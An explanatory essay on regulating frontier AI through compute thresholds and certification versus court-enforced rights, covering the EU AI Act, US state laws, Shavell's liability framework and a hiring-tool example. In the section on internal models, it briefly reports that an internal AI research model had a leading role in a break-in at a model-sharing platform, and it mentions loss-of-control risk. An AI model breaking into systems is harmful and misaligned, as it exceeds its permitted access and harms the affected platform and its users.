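# Regulating AI by measured thresholds or by individual rights in court

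## Acting before harm by measurement, or after harm through courts

Governments have two broad legal methods for controlling AI systems. Metric-based regulation bases duties on a measured quantity, such as the computing used to develop a system, its score on a test or its error rate. Rights-based adjudication allows a person, or a body acting for people, to ask a court or other authority to find that someone violated a legal right and to order a remedy.

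Two examples from the European Union show the difference. In the first, a company planning a new language model calculates that training it will take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, the company has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. This duty applies even if no one has complained or been harmed and the model does not exist yet. In the second, a bank's software rejects a loan application. The applicant sues, arguing that the bank broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over their personal data and restricts decisions made by machines alone. The case depends on what happened to the applicant, regardless of how much computing the software needed.

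In the EU and in US states such as California, laws on the most capable models mostly use numbers to decide who has duties, as the notification rule does. None of these laws certifies such a model as safe because it reached a score.

### What the numbers measure

Training a model means running data through it and adjusting its internal values, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes. A common rule of thumb for large language models is six operations per parameter in use for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would need about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. Developers have to reserve that much computing capacity well ahead, and *Recital 112*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, links the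 early notice to this planning.

Compute measures how much calculation went into training a model. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a hospital's network.

Both measurements are proxies for the frontier risk that worries lawmakers, meaning severe, widespread harm that the most capable models make possible through help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a loss of human control. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, warns that some of these harms could be irreversible and notes that experts disagree about how probable they are. The AI Act uses a broader term, systemic risk. Under the definition quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, this can include the effects of a model's reach in the EU market, as well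 as foreseeable damage to public health, security or fundamental rights.

### Triggers and pass marks

A trigger is a number that decides whether duties apply to a model or company, like the headcount above which an employer must publish its pay gap. A pass mark is a number that a system must meet before anyone may sell or use it, like the exhaust limit for a new car.

The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is a fairly soft trigger. Crossing it creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the Act's text as amended in July 2026. Under the procedure on the Commission's *Article 52* page, the company may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission may also designate a model on other criteria, on its own initiative or after an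 alert from its scientific panel, so a model below the threshold can still fall under the rules. California's equivalent threshold is 10^26.

Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer takes on further duties, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists as notification, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The developer must evaluate the model as part of this work, but no fixed score determines whether it can go on the market. Under the relevant articles, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a company may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard) replaces it. Such a standard could contain numerical limits, which would give models above the threshold a required score.

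Some writers favor approval regulation for frontier AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a scheme in which a developer would need a regulator's permission, much as a drug company does.

A poorly chosen number does different damage as a trigger for duties than as a pass mark for safety. If compute tracks danger poorly, a compute trigger burdens some harmless models with paperwork and leaves some dangerous ones without duties, though a regulator with the power to designate models can correct part of this. A bad pass mark gives a dangerous model official approval. In discussing which companies a policy should cover, Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". That description would be much harder to defend for a number used to declare a model safe.

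### Who goes to court, and for whom

A legal right is an interest that the law protects for a particular holder, who can insist on it. The GDPR, for example, gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them, to have it corrected or erased, and to object to its use. A private claim asks a court to enforce such a right. The claimant decides whether to sue and when to settle, must prove most of the case, and receives whatever the court awards, usually money or an order.

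Much of the litigation over AI harm falls under tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Polisar notes in *From Individual to System Blame* that tort judgments come only after an accident, while officials can enforce a regulation before one. But a court can also act when harm is only threatened, by issuing an injunction, an order to stop or change some conduct.

Two other proceedings can end in the same court and are easy to confuse with a private claim. In the first, a regulator finds that a company broke a rule and fines it. The money goes to the government, and in many systems a judge sees the case only if the company appeals. In the second, a public prosecutor, such as a US state attorney general, brings a civil suit in the name of the public for penalties or an injunction, without charging anyone with a crime. In both, a public official chooses the target, controls the argument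 and can drop the case. A person the company hurt may receive nothing, even if their complaint started the case.

Both approaches can lead to court, so a judge's involvement does not show which one is being used. A developer that crosses a compute threshold without notifying anyone may well contest a fine in court, and the whole dispute will be about a metric.

### Laws that mix the two

Almost all statutes combine the two approaches. The GDPR, the usual example of a law built on individual rights, also requires companies to assess the risks before using personal data in a way likely to endanger people, and it lets national regulators fine them.

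The AI Act leans towards acting before harm, but it also gives individuals some rights. Article 86 lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" when someone uses a high-risk AI system to reach a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on that person, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which pressed for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge a refusal of credit or housing if they cannot find out why a machine refused them. A commentary from AlgoSoc is less optimistic about the right, because the GDPR already has an equivalent and the new right covers only high-risk systems.

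The Act also lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority* says the authority takes complaints into account in its surveillance work, but does not require it to rule on each one. People must look to other EU and national law for remedies when AI violates their rights, according to the European Commission's *Recital 170*.

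People have even fewer ways to challenge the developers of the most capable models. A company that builds its own product on someone else's model may complain to the Commission that the model's developer neglected its duties, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, also has a general complaint form, but PPC Land reports in *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* that the form excludes breaches of those duties. The rights in the Act mostly concern decisions about individuals, and frontier duties are mainly a matter between the developer and the Commission.

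Scholars disagree about whether EU digital law is rights-based at all. The best-known argument that it is appears in legal scholar Anu Bradford's 2023 book *Digital Empires*, which describes an EU model founded on fundamental rights and a fair marketplace. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, treat this as the academic consensus and reject it. They view law as a practical answer to the circumstances of its time, and European history since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 as an effort to contain risk among rival states. After comparing EU and US rules in five fields, from data privacy to misinformation, they argue that the rights in the GDPR and the AI Act are instruments for managing risk and keeping institutions stable. They dispute the assumption that any country that takes rights seriously ought to copy Europe, but they do not claim that the American approach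 is better.

The argument works better for the AI Act, which sorts systems by risk, than for the GDPR. A person entitled to erasure under the GDPR can enforce that right whatever the legislature's reasons for granting it. The historical premise is also too broad: if laws are generally pragmatic responses to their moment, few rights anywhere would count as genuine. But the paper's warning about vocabulary is sound. Mei and Sag count about 15 references to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights in the AI Act, but the complaint rules show that a statute can invoke rights often and still give an individual little to enforce against a frontier developer.

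### Shavell's four tests

The economist Steven Shavell developed the standard framework for choosing between rules in advance and payment afterwards. His paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) compares safety regulation with liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. The comparison depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer could pay, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

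The reasoning behind them starts with a company that spends x on precautions and then has probability p(x) of causing an accident with harm h. Society does best when the total, x + p(x)h, is as low as possible. If the company must always pay in full for the harm it causes, its own cost equals that total, so it will choose the right precautions without a regulator. Now suppose that its assets, A, are smaller than h, and that victims succeed in suing only with probability q. The company's own cost falls to x + q·p(x)·A, and it will tend to spend too little on safety.

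Liability has the advantage where companies understand a risk better than officials do, because it lets the companies choose the precautions. This seems to favour liability for frontier AI, since developers know more about their models than any outsider. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity" in the industry, with gaps in public knowledge about training data, security practices and testing before release. But negligence, the most common form of liability, requires a court to decide how much care was reasonable, and the court then needs the same knowledge the regulator lacked. *Certified Safe* argues that current models are so poorly understood that proving negligence would be extremely difficult. Strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it was, avoids the question of care, but the court must still establish what caused the harm.

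**Ability to pay.** Lawyers call a wrongdoer judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says this problem affects large firms as well as individuals, and reports strong evidence of it in studies of environmental damage. Suppose a frontier AI developer worth $20 billion has a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A safety measure that costs $100 million and halves that chance would save society $500 million in expected harm. But the developer, which can pay at most $20 billion, would save only $10 million in expected payments, so it would not buy the measure if liability were its only incentive. Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap, but only for the harm it covers.

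Wrongdoers may escape suit because victims don't know that they were harmed, or by whom, or don't think a lawsuit is worth the trouble. Rose-Ackerman's *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* cites research in which only one in ten injuries attributable to medical malpractice led to a lawsuit, and argues that statutes work better where harm is diffuse or has no single identifiable source. In theory, courts could correct for this by raising damages. If only one wrongdoer in ten pays, tenfold damages restore the incentive to take care. This doesn't work for a catastrophe so large that the company couldn't pay even the ordinary damages. With frontier AI, the harm may also come through a customer who misused the model, and a court must then decide how much of it the developer is responsible for.

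**Running costs.** Regulation costs money every year, whether or not anything goes wrong, while liability costs arise mostly after harm. For this reason Rose-Ackerman considers tort law the better tool for very improbable events. A catastrophe from a frontier model may be one, in which case this consideration favours liability, while companies' limited ability to pay for the harm favours regulation. A measured threshold somewhat weakens the cost argument against regulation, because only a few companies are supervised. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimates that victims receive roughly half of what US tort litigation awards, compared with about 85% under the federal administrative programme for vaccine injuries.

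Shavell assigns ordinary torts mainly to liability and serious hazards to health or the environment to direct rules. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) showed formally that using both systems is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and make mistakes, while some wrongdoers escape suit or cannot pay. This result is theoretical and assumes that companies weigh costs rationally. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that courts make mistakes too, and that unpredictable verdicts deter companies from useful activity, which is a further reason to set some standards in advance.

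The four tests also leave out some of the reasons people go to court, because they rank legal systems only by how efficiently each prevents harm. Rose-Ackerman points out that tort law compensates victims, which a safety rule does not do. The loan applicant may simply want to know why the bank refused and to have a person reconsider the application.

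## The case for compute thresholds

A regulator that wants to act before a frontier model hurts anyone has to choose which companies to watch while it still knows little about their models. Supporters of compute thresholds think training compute is the best basis for that choice. A developer can estimate it before training ends and would find it expensive to hide, and few firms can afford a run large enough to cross the threshold. A developer that crosses it also has duties whether or not anyone could ever sue. In a lawsuit, someone has to discover an injury, trace it to a company and prove the link, and under Shavell's framework, many wrongdoers would be expected to escape at those steps.

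Compute can be an imprecise measure of danger and still be good enough to decide who must look for danger, because most of what crossing the threshold requires is looking and reporting. The European Commission takes this practical view in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether something counts as a general-purpose AI model, the AI Act's term for a model able to do a wide range of tasks. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable criterion for now. Recital 111 of the Act, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, is more demanding and says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. The 10^25 FLOP threshold may not meet that standard.

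Compute thresholds may also help regulators learn enough to write better rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. They propose making a few companies disclose what they know and letting officials check it, so that later rules can be based on evidence. A compute threshold suits that purpose fairly well because it is meant to identify the companies most likely to know something worth disclosing.

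### Working out the number

The Commission's guidelines write the six-operations rule of thumb as a formula for large language models of the standard "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C stands for training compute, P for parameters and D for training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

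Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) and 15 trillion tokens of data (1.5 × 10^13):

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A model estimated at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is at 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. The Commission accepts estimates that the company believes are accurate within 30%, here a range of about 2.5 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25. That whole range is above the EU threshold and below California's. A model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP is a harder case, because a 30% error could put it over the EU threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company in that position should keep tracking its compute during and after training, and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold.

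A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's worked examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model would need about 9,400 chips running for 90 days. Because one method uses the model's design and the other uses the data centre's logs, an official who doubted one estimate could ask for the other.

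Deciding what to count is less straightforward. The EU total adds together the compute used for the main training run and for fine-tuning (further training after the main run). If a company generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety testing and failed experiments. In distillation, where a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a "parent" model, the company may also leave out the compute used to train the parent. This keeps the accounting simple, but a distilled model can have much of its parent's ability while the company reports only a fraction of the compute.

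### How hidden, and how few?

The claim that compute is hard to hide rests more on inference than on evidence. A company that bought 9,400 chips at an assumed $25,000 each would spend about $235 million, and the seller, the data centre's builders and the electricity supplier would all know something about it. But if the company rented the chips at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost about $40 million, and a run just over the EU threshold would cost about $11 million. A large cloud provider might not find such a customer unusual.

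The EU and state rules rely on developers to report their own compute figures rather than measuring use at data centres directly. Concealment is risky because a company would have to lie to a regulator about something many of its engineers know. This is a real deterrent for a large firm with products on sale, but a weaker one for a developer beyond the regulator's reach.

The number of companies a compute threshold covers is easier to check, though only roughly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, Epoch tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true figures are probably higher, since developers often keep their compute secret. Even so, these are few models by the standards of product regulation, and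 one developer may account for several of them.

The number of models covered by a compute threshold may not stay small. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) reports Epoch's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems would then cover hundreds, and it wants a definition based on dangerous capabilities. This is a good argument for revising the threshold regularly but a less persuasive one against having a threshold, because lawmakers can raise it or, as several have done, add a test of the developer's size.

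### Notification and rebuttal under the AI Act

Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, even if the compute threshold doesn't change. The Commission must also amend the thresholds under Article 51 when necessary, for example because better algorithms or hardware have changed what a given amount of compute can produce.

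The company planning the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model should estimate the model's training compute before the main training run begins. Article 52 gives it two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows the model will cross the threshold. The Commission expects the notice to give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the company reached it.

A company that claims an exception in the same notice carries the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Useful evidence would include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and details of the model's design and data. Promising strong safeguards would not help, because the Commission's position is that a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk, and that the safeguards belong in the company's risk management. The systemic-risk duties apply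 while the Commission considers the argument, so a company cannot delay them by submitting a weak one.

If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. This route should become more useful as the frontier advances. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP might be among the most advanced in one year and well behind two years later, and its developer could then use benchmark scores to show that it had fallen behind.

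### Designation below the line

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII*. These include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute (or the cost, time or energy of training), and the model's kinds of input and output. In its FAQ, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, because their danger may depend more on what they can operate than on how long they were trained.

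A company that disagrees with such a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new, detailed reasons. If a company doesn't report that its model has crossed the compute threshold, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the company. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

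Designation is the best reply to the complaint that a fixed threshold misses small, dangerous models. But it depends on the regulator, its scientific panel or somebody else noticing such a model, because companies have had to report only the models that cross the threshold.

### Duties once over the line

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. *Article 55* spells out the further duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

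- evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise during development;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect both the model and the physical equipment it runs on against attack.

These instructions are broad, and much of the detail is in the voluntary code of practice. According to CSIS, the code sets reporting deadlines by type of incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. It also calls for outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find suitable experts. A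 company that does not follow the code or a European standard must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

The duties last as long as the model is in use. Another company that modifies the model can also acquire duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary customers would use to fine-tune it.

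### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaching them. Models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the powers the AI Office gained on 2 August 2026. The Office can now request information, seek access to a model in order to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The maximum fine for a company with sales of $20 billion would be $600 million, and the Office would not have to identify an injured person before imposing it.

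The Commission describes these powers as a fallback. It still prefers the "technical compliance dialogue", a private discussion with the developer about its testing and safeguards. It also says most of the relevant companies have signed the code of practice. The dialogue may well produce more information than litigation would, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company improved its practices or persuaded the Office that they were good enough.

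The AI Office quickly took its first formal step, sending requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler (2026) in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, says that supervision had been very cooperative until then and reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents and procedures ready. The Office also opened a whistleblower tool, which helps address the system's main weakness, its reliance on companies to report on themselves.

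Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. If it supervised only the eighteen or so models in Epoch's count, it would have two people per model. Such a team can read reports and question developers, and might examine a few models closely, but it could hardly repeat all the developers' tests. If the threshold covered 200 models, the unit would have only one person for every five or six. This is one reason the small number of covered companies matters so much to the case for thresholds.

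### The American state laws

The American threshold began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order used 10^26 FLOP as a trigger for reporting to the federal government. According to the Center for Data Innovation, no model on the market had exceeded that threshold at the time. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. State law still uses the 10^26 figure.

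California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish basic information when it releases the model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

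An early version of New York's RAISE Act included a test of training cost and covered some distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both with California's language. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. CSIS reports that it also requires third-party evaluations, whereas California and New York dropped similar provisions during drafting and ask developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

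The table compares these laws with the EU rules and with a proposal from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

| | Compute trigger | Company-size test | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable | None | 2 to 15 days, by type | In the code, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million revenue for heavier duties | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Optional, with disclosure |
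| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Optional, with disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | As in California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Required |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 FLOP | $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | 15 days | Required |

The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model would give its developer a full set of duties under EU law and none under the three state laws, however rich the developer. The states also lack the Commission's power to designate a smaller model. CSIS notes that a draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general propose ways to deal with dangerous smaller developers, but the legislature would have had to authorise extending the law to them, and the provision was dropped.

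Supporters of the state laws see their light requirements as a strength. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. To limit duplication, all three laws also let developers meet some duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

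But a published framework is largely a company's account of its own precautions. California law sets no substantive safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Governor Gavin Newsom's proposal of 18 November 2026 includes baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and emergency power to shut down AI systems, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*. It would also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill containing a shutdown provision in 2024, and such provisions had since seemed to have no chance of becoming law.

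### Adding a test of money

Anthropic (2026) published its proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, in June, mainly for the US federal government. It would cover developers whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is lower than the states', so it would include many models that state laws don't cover, while the financial test would exclude small developers.

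The spending test in Anthropic's plan fills a gap in the state laws. A well-funded laboratory could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP while selling almost nothing, and in California it would face only the lighter duties. Anthropic's plan would cover it because of its research budget. But the plan would not cover a company with $300 million in AI revenue and an $800 million research budget, even if it had the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model from the example, whereas the EU would.

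Covered companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. Anthropic also sets out options for letting a government agency block deployment, including one that would require the agency to go to court first.

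Anthropic would itself be subject to these rules, so its proposal is some evidence of what a large developer can bear, but this also gives the company an interest in duties that resemble its existing practice. Anthropic does openly acknowledge a weakness in the compute threshold, which is that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

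### Models that never leave the company

A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. This internal use became a pressing issue after OpenAI reported that an internal research model had the largest confirmed role in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers in-house models. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only those models, and notes that it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Andrš (2026) disagrees in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by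 It*, arguing that companies cannot assume an in-house model is out of scope.

The Act's preamble gives Andrš's side some support. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might not meet those conditions. But the Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market, and a recital cannot easily override a definition. For a model that stays entirely inside the company, IAPP's reading seems safer until the EU's Court of Justice decides.

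The dispute matters less for a model that the company intends to sell. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main training run, so the company has to start assessing risks long before release. That leaves a gap for models that a company builds only for its own use, perhaps to do AI research.

California has less difficulty here because SB 53 imposes duties on developers who train a model, whether or not anyone sells it. Large developers must cover the risks of internal use in their safety frameworks and send the state regular summaries of their assessments. Anthropic's proposal would similarly require a developer's risk reports to cover any internal model substantially riskier than those it offers customers.

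## The case for certification by tests and standards

Regulators use compute thresholds to decide which companies to watch, whereas certification requires a company to check the product itself against set requirements before selling it. The EU has long regulated machinery and medical devices this way. The maker of an infusion pump, for example, must show that the pump meets safety requirements before a hospital can buy one, so regulators don't have to wait for a patient to suffer an overdose before they can act.

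The strongest reason to certify AI systems by testing them is that many of the people they harm will never find out. Suppose employers use a hiring tool to screen a million applicants a year, and it wrongly rejects 2% of them, or 20,000 people. Few will know that software rejected them, and those who do will see only their own result. If the tool also rejects women more often than men, the pattern appears only when someone looks at thousands of results together. A tester who runs the tool on a large set of past applications can find the pattern before the tool goes on sale. Correcting it then protects every later applicant, including those who would never have complained. If the testing cost €200,000, that would be 20 cents per applicant in the first year.

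Checking before sale also makes the vendor produce the evidence. A rejected applicant who sues must build a case against companies that hold nearly all the relevant records, whereas a vendor seeking certification has to open its own records and show that the tool meets the requirements. The case for certification assumes that the test measures the right thing, which is harder to ensure for a general-purpose model than for a single-purpose device such as a pump.

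### A hiring tool on its way to market

Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment among the uses that make an AI system high-risk. The Act makes an exception for systems that do only a narrow preparatory task and pose no significant risk, but not if they profile people. Software that reads CVs and ranks applicants by their likely performance profiles them, so its provider, the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must carry out a conformity assessment against Articles 9 to 15.

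| Article | Subject | What the provider of the hiring tool must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Work out how the tool could harm applicants, reduce those risks and test the result |
| 10 | Data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative training data and look for bias in it |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Write a file from which an authority can judge compliance |
| 12 | Logging | Make the tool record events automatically, so that someone can trace a faulty ranking |
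| 13 | Information for users | Tell employers what the tool does, where it fails and for whom it works less well |
| 14 | Human oversight | Enable a recruiter to understand, override or stop the tool |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and declare the accuracy |

Detecting ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts. The Act's new Article 4a, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers use such data where it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

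Under Article 43, the provider of a hiring tool does the checking alone, as do the providers of credit-scoring tools and most other systems in Annex III. The provider verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing and handling complaints) meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its technical file and confirms that it built the tool, and plans to monitor it, as the file describes.

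A notified body is an outside testing organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. The provider of a face-recognition system needs one if it has not fully applied harmonised standards. Many medical devices need one under their own legislation, and the same assessment then covers the AI requirements. But the amended Article 43 does not require a manufacturer to use a notified body merely because a product contains high-risk AI. If the product's own law allows self-assessment for manufacturers that follow harmonised standards, a manufacturer may assess itself only if it has also applied standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements.

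Machinery, the classic example of a product that needs a safety check before sale, is now largely outside the scheme. The law firm COBALT (2026) explains that the Commission will set safety requirements for AI in industrial robots and similar equipment through separate rules.

Once the hiring tool meets the requirements, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years. It also adds the CE mark, in digital form if the product is only software, and registers the tool in an EU database. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

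The CE mark an employer sees on a hiring tool is therefore the provider's own promise that the tool complies. The provider chose the tests, ran them and graded the results, so the comparison with a medical device is weaker than it first seems. Still, a provider that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It must also have the technical file ready before anyone complains, so an inspector who arrives two years later can compare the provider's claims with what the tool does.

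### Accuracy without a pass mark

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no percentage. The provider must declare the level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 9 comes a little closer to a pass mark because it requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but the provider defines those thresholds unless a standard does.

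The choice of metric can matter as much as the number. Suppose the vendor tests its tool on 1,000 old applications, 200 of which experienced recruiters judged strong. The tool also picks 200, and 140 of them match the recruiters' choices. It misses 60 strong candidates and picks 60 weak ones, so it is right about 880 of the 1,000 applications, and the vendor can report 88% accuracy. The vendor could also truthfully report that the tool finds 70% of strong candidates. Software that rejected everybody would score 80% on the first measure and zero on the second.

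The statute sets no required figure, which is sensible because no single one would suit both a CV ranker and a tumour detector. Declared figures are still useful because employers can use them to compare products, and a vendor that declares 88% on the basis of a rigged test has broken the law. But a vendor whose tool finds only half the strong candidates can currently argue that half is appropriate, and an inspector who disagrees has no official figure to cite.

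### The standards and the delay

Harmonised standards could fill that gap. The European Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, and their joint committee JTC 21 writes the drafts. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each finished standard against the Act. If it approves the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and a system that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then demonstrate compliance another way.

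The Commission requested AI standards in May 2023, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, arrived more than three years later. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission announced the Official Journal reference on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

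EN 18286 covers the quality management system required by Article 17. The vendor can use it to organise its testing, but it doesn't set how accurate a CV ranker must be. Standards for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 were further behind. In May 2026, JTC 21's texts on risk management and logging were still drafts at the enquiry stage, when national members vote and comment, according to the title pages of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

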